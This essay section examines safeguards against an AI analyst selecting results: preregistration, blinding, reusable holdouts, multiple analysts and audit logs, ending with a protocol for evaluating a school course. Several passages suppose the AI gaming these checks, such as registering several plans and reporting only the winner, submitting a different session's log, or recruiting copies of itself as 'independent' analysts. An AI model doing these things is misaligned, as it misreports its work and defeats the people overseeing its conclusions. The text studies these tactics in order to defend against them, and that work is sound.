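A checker who can rerun the answerer, and not just its code, can test for selection more directly. The checker could repeatedly shuffle the labels for who took the course and have the answerer analyse each shuffled dataset from scratch. An answerer whose choices do not depend on the results should find a significant effect about 5% of the time. If it finds one 30% of the time, something in its procedure is producing false positives, even if every log looks reasonable. A faulty standard error could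 also produce them, so the checker would have to rule out such errors before blaming selection.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose two checks based on a similar idea, using altered data to test whether an agent can reliably tell signal from noise. In Miao and colleagues' experiment with shuffled immigration figures, agents with opposing beliefs still reported different effects, so such a test can expose steering. Unlike a log, it shows what the agent does with different data, which is what matters for forking paths. But it measures the agent's general tendency, so it cannot prove that the agent selected any particular result.

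## Which safeguards reduce the freedom, and by how much?

A checker who sees only a finished analysis often cannot tell whether the analyst chose it for its result, so it may be better to remove the opportunity beforehand. An analyst can commit to a plan before seeing results, work without seeing the data that will settle the question, leave some choices to other people, or disclose every attempt. Human researchers already use all of these safeguards, but an analyst could comply with any one of them and still have considerable choice over the result.

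### Committing to a plan

*Preregistration* means posting a dated plan in a public registry before seeing the results. An analyst who follows a complete plan avoids forking paths. In a *Registered Report*, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone collects data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can then make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, and more than 300 journals have adopted the format.

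Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

Publication bias alone could produce a gap this large. If 44% of all studies succeed, and journals print every success but only about 3% of the failures, then 96% of published studies will be successes. Researchers may also save Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much flexible analysis contributed.

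Other comparisons suggest the same conclusion. *Registered reports* examined 60 papers on topics such as extrasensory perception, 25 of them Registered Reports. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two comparisons in psychology that mix Registered Reports with ordinary preregistration. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies linking brain measures to psychological traits; only 26 mentioned a preregistration.

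| Positive or significant results | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Parapsychology, Registered Reports only (share of tests) | 8% | 28% |
| Psychology, two mixed comparisons | 64% and 48% | 79% and 66% |
| Brain associations (at least one per study) | 81% | 97% |

The parapsychology figures are the easiest to interpret, because most scientists think there is nothing to find. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The confidence interval for the registered papers, 4% to 17%, includes 5%, while the interval for the others starts at 21%.

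A plan restricts only the choices it mentions. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) scored 105 plans on how far they restricted 29 kinds of researcher freedom. A score of 0 meant no restriction, 2 meant a complete and precise one, and 3 meant that the plan also ruled out any departure. The median plan averaged 0.57 when written on a form with little guidance and 0.81 when written on a detailed form with 26 questions. The table shows how many plans scored 2 or 3 on some of the analytic choices.

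| Decision point | Little guidance | Detailed form |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to include or exclude | 28% | 35% |
| Statistical model | 23% | 33% |
| Outliers | 9% | 23% |
| Threshold and other rules of inference | 2% | 10% |
| Missing data | 0% | 6% |
| Switching to another main outcome | 0% | 0% |

The last row reflects a strict test, since a plan passed only if it stated that the researchers would use no other outcome. But the other rows show that most plans left room to decide later. Two people reading the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

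Researchers also depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from a leading psychology journal. Two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 contained at least one change that the authors had not fully disclosed. Such changes involved exclusions in 12 studies and the statistical analysis in 13. In autism research, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that 28% of manuscripts either followed the plan or disclosed every change. Many changes are sensible, but readers who don't know about them will trust the p-value too much.

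An AI system could preregister its analysis more effectively than people do. It can register its code, which leaves little room for interpretation, and a program can check that the registered code produced the report. The harder problem is that the system may already have information that reveals the result when it registers the code.

### When the analysis takes minutes

A timestamp shows that a plan existed by a certain moment. That is enough if researchers have not yet recruited anyone, because there are no results to look at. It proves much less when the data already exist. Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 specifications and chose one in about 15 minutes. An answerer with the school's data could do the same, register the chosen specification as its plan, and run it again. The report would match the plan, but the search would still have raised the false-positive rate, which went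 from 2.5% to 18% in the earlier model of 100 correlated specifications.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. When the data already exist, this rule works only if someone withholds them from the AI system until it has registered its hypotheses, because the registration timestamp doesn't show whether the system had already run an analysis.

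*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another safeguard for studies in which a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts. The researcher tries out prompts and settings on current models, then registers the final version together with a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterwards, so the researcher can't have tuned the prompt to that model.

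Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available. In the other, they judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of consecutive days from a food diary, with no diet or other intervention in between. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four developers. They counted a result as manipulated if it overshot the true answer by at least 3 percentage points, then checked whether the same combination did so on the next model.

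| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0% written by AI | 50% lower on the second day |
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Carried over to the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Manipulated share of all usable results | 12% | 24% |

The last row, counted from their published results, is a baseline for the carry-over rates. In the food diaries, a combination that had worked on one model worked on the next about as often as any other, so picking it in advance gained the researcher almost nothing. In the peer reviews, such a combination worked on the next model about twice as often as average. One prompt that presented ten reviews at a time overshot on three models in a row.

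The 3-point threshold is also low. In the food diaries, a result on 100 pairs must reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only two of the 184 usable results did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small shifts than about publishable false findings.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. Seven combinations had worked on the last model released before they registered, and one of them worked on the first qualifying model released afterwards. When they simulated a researcher who chose the combination strategically, the protocol blocked at least 60% of manipulated results, and at least half when they considered only one developer's models, though some of those samples were tiny. The median wait for a new model would have been about 10 days.

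Waiting for a newer model would not have replaced registration. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a manipulated result with at least one combination, and a researcher free to search would have found it.

An answerer could get around the protocol by privately registering several combinations and reporting only the one that works. If each has a 27% chance of carrying over and the outcomes are independent, five registrations give a 79% chance that at least one does. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every plan public. A system run by an AI developer might also have access to the next model before its release. The protocol also doesn't help the school, because its test scores will be the same whichever model analyses them.

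### Hiding the answer from the analyst

In a *blind analysis*, the analyst makes analytic choices using data that hide the result. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* describes one method, in which an independent data guardian shuffles the values to remove any links between variables. The analyst can still see how skewed the scores are and how many are missing, and can test the code. The guardian supplies the real data only after the analyst has registered the plan.

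Drug trials combine blinding with other controls. *Addressing researcher fraud* describes an ideal procedure in which the American regulator approves the analysis plan, a second programmer validates the code, and staff lock the database. The researchers learn who received the drug only after all three steps.

Blinding also lets analysts fix a flawed plan without the results influencing the fix. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, the analyst found an inconsistency in the registered plan and corrected it while still blinded.

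*Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* reports some direct evidence that blinding changes results. An experimenter who did not know that the test was about blinding measured nerve connections in normal mice and in mice with a mutation that causes motor neurone disease. The two groups did not differ significantly when the experimenter did not know which mice had the mutation, but when the same person knew, the connections looked about 20% smaller in the diseased mice (p = 0.0017). The blinded measurements covered only a subset of the cells, so the smaller sample may explain part of the difference between the two results.

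Blinding is easy to get wrong. If the guardian shuffles the record of who took the school's course but leaves in the attendance record, the pupil who missed six of eight sessions must have been on the course. An answerer could see that this pupil's score fell and that dropping the pupil would make the course look more effective. It could also look up the original data, if they are public, or remember published findings from its training. Few researchers use blinding, and none of the 515 brain studies from 2024 reported a blind analysis.

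Held-out data, which the analyst uses only after the analysis is final, offer similar protection. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an AI agent searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts, and the researcher assembled the final test data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the search ended. The paper warns that an agent with internet access could download the test data, and recommends cutting that access or restricting which files the agent can open.

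Small datasets don't have enough data to hold some out. If the school held out ten of its twenty pupils, the standard error would rise from about 1.7 points for all twenty to about 2.4 for those ten, and the test would usually fail to detect even a real 4-point effect.

Held-out data expose findings that depend on luck in one sample, but they don't determine which measure to use. AI agents that studied the SPY fund found that its trading volume grew when measured in dollars but shrank when measured in shares. Both trends could hold up in new data, so an agent could still choose which one to report.

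### Using the same held-out data many times

Held-out data lose some of their value each time an analyst sees a score on them and adjusts the analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits how much each answer reveals. The analyst sees all of the training data but can reach the held-out data, or *holdout*, only through the algorithm. It works like this:

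1. The analyst submits a question about an average, such as the share of cases that a model predicts correctly.
2. The algorithm calculates that average on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
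5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single record, so the analyst cannot gradually reconstruct the holdout's quirks from the answers. Questions that pass step 3 reveal very little, so their number can grow exponentially with n, the number of records in the holdout. The budget for disagreements must grow more slowly than n². Hardt (2015), one of the algorithm's designers, writes in *The reusable holdout* that the number of uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer more than about n² such questions from an adversary who adapts to the answers and knows the true distribution.

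The constants in these growth rates are large. Suppose an analyst has a budget of one and wants 100 answers, all within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. The formula proven by Dwork and colleagues then requires about 1.4 million held-out records. If the analyst had fixed the 100 questions in advance, a standard bound would require about 415. The algorithm's guarantee is therefore of no use to a school with twenty pupils, though the algorithm may do much better in practice, because Dwork and colleagues chose simple formulas over tight ones.

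A simpler option is to reveal only whether each analysis passed. An analyst who runs ten tests, choosing each after seeing the earlier pass-or-fail results, could end up running any of 1,023 different tests, counting every possible sequence of results. Dividing a 5% error rate among all of them keeps the overall rate at 5%, but raises the z-score required in a one-sided test from 1.64 to about 3.9. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this kind of accounting for AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on one benchmark.

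Such corrections may be stricter than most analysts need. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites several studies in which reusing a benchmark caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. But that theory allows for an analyst trying to exploit the holdout, and an answerer biased towards a particular result may behave more like that analyst than most researchers do.

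### Giving the choices to someone else

If the head teacher writes the brief, deciding which pupils count, what the course must achieve and what would count as success, the answerer cannot adjust those choices to suit its answer. It could do so if it were asked to draft the brief itself. In the DACA study, tighter instructions narrowed the range of the middle half of estimates only once the teams also received clean data, so whoever writes the brief should prepare the data too. That person also has preferences, so they should finish the brief before anyone sees results.

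Separate AI agents can divide the work in the same way. In Gao and Xiao's system for assessing published papers, one agent records which estimate counts as the headline result, and a person reviews that choice before the run starts. The agent that lists the options does not see which ones the validating agent will reject. Scripts generate every number in the final report, so no agent can mistype a number or change it to look better. But the agents may share blind spots if they run on similar models.

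Another option is to have independent analysts answer the same question. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, asked a panel of 50 methodologists to agree on how to do this. Their ten recommendations include:

- Decide how many analysts to recruit, and who is eligible, before recruiting them.
- Give them the question without revealing the expected answer or a preferred method.
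- Keep them from discussing their analyses until all have submitted a first report.
- Make each analyst explain how the conclusion follows from the results.
- Publish the code, results and conclusions of every analysis that its author has not withdrawn, and report how many analysts withdrew and why.

The organisers can also give analysts simulated data and run the finished code on the real data themselves, which adds blinding.

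Aczel and colleagues say that one extra analyst, or a handful, is often enough to check a conclusion. They cite two papers in the same surgical journal that drew opposite conclusions from the same data about whether a retrieval bag prevents infections after appendix surgery. The red-card study gives a rough idea of how often extra analysts would disagree. Since 31% of its teams found no significant bias, one extra analyst would have contradicted a claim of bias 31% of the time. At least one of three would have done so 67% of the time, and at least one of five 84% of the time.

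Those figures apply only if the analysts are independent. An answerer could undermine that independence by recruiting copies of itself, which share its habits, or by showing the other analysts its analysis first. In the trial with the farming cooperative, people who worked alongside an agent adopted its choices 86% of the time. Someone other than the answerer should therefore choose the analysts and collect their reports.

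### Disclosing every attempt

Complete logs make selection easier to catch, although the auditors in Luo and colleagues' experiment still missed a third of the cases. The logs also let a reader see where the reported result falls among all the specifications the answerer ran. An m-value gives similar information for a wider collection of specifications.

When a language model produces the data, the prompts matter as much as the code. Under Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers report the complete prompts word for word, because a paraphrase can hide a change that affects the results. They also report the exact model version, settings, date of access, limits on retries, and how they treat refused or garbled replies. They must disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is a normal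 part of designing a study, but readers should know if the fifteenth was the first to give the expected pattern.

Most of these safeguards depend on honest reporting. An answerer could run its search in one session and submit the log of another, or work out, without running anything, which specification will succeed. A log is more trustworthy if the system holding the data records every access automatically and the answerer cannot edit the record.

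### A protocol for the school

Suppose the school wants an AI system to determine whether the course is worth its price, which the head teacher thinks would require a gain of 5 points. The twenty pupils have taken both tests, but the answerer has not seen the scores. The safeguards could fit together like this:

1. The head teacher writes a brief. It asks for the effect of being offered a place, so every pupil counts, and tells the analyst to compare later scores while allowing for earlier ones. The answer is "yes" if the estimate reaches 5 points and the 95% confidence interval lies above zero, "no" if the whole interval lies below 5, and "undecided" otherwise.
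2. A data guardian removes the attendance record, shuffles the labels for who took the course, and gives the answerer the result in a system with no internet access.
3. The answerer writes its code and registers it with the guardian.
4. The guardian runs the code once on the real labels.
5. Three other analysts, whom the guardian chooses, follow the same brief without seeing the answerer's work.
6. The guardian publishes all four analyses, with the prompts and the access log.

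| Decision point | What restricts it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand and exclusions | The brief | Whether the brief asks the right question |
| Outcome measure | The brief | What the test covers |
| Control variables and model | Blinding and a single run | Any defensible option, chosen without seeing its result |
| Standard errors | Blinding and the other analysts | How to allow for pupils who share a teacher |
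| Threshold and verdict rule | The brief | Whether 5 points is a sensible target |
| Number of attempts | The guardian's log | Attempts on a copy of the data held elsewhere |

Under the protocol, the answerer could still analyse the school's numbers by comparing average changes (p = 0.096), comparing ranks (p of about 0.08) or adjusting final scores for earlier ones (p = 0.11). The confidence interval includes both zero and 5 points in each case, so the verdict is always "undecided". Without the protocol, the answerer could have reported that the course works by dropping the injured pupil or using a one-sided test.

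If all the course pupils had the same teacher, allowing for that would usually widen the interval and leave the conclusion unchanged. But if the test copied questions from the course materials, all four analysts would find the same inflated gain. To prevent that, the school would need someone with no stake in the course to choose the test before the course began.
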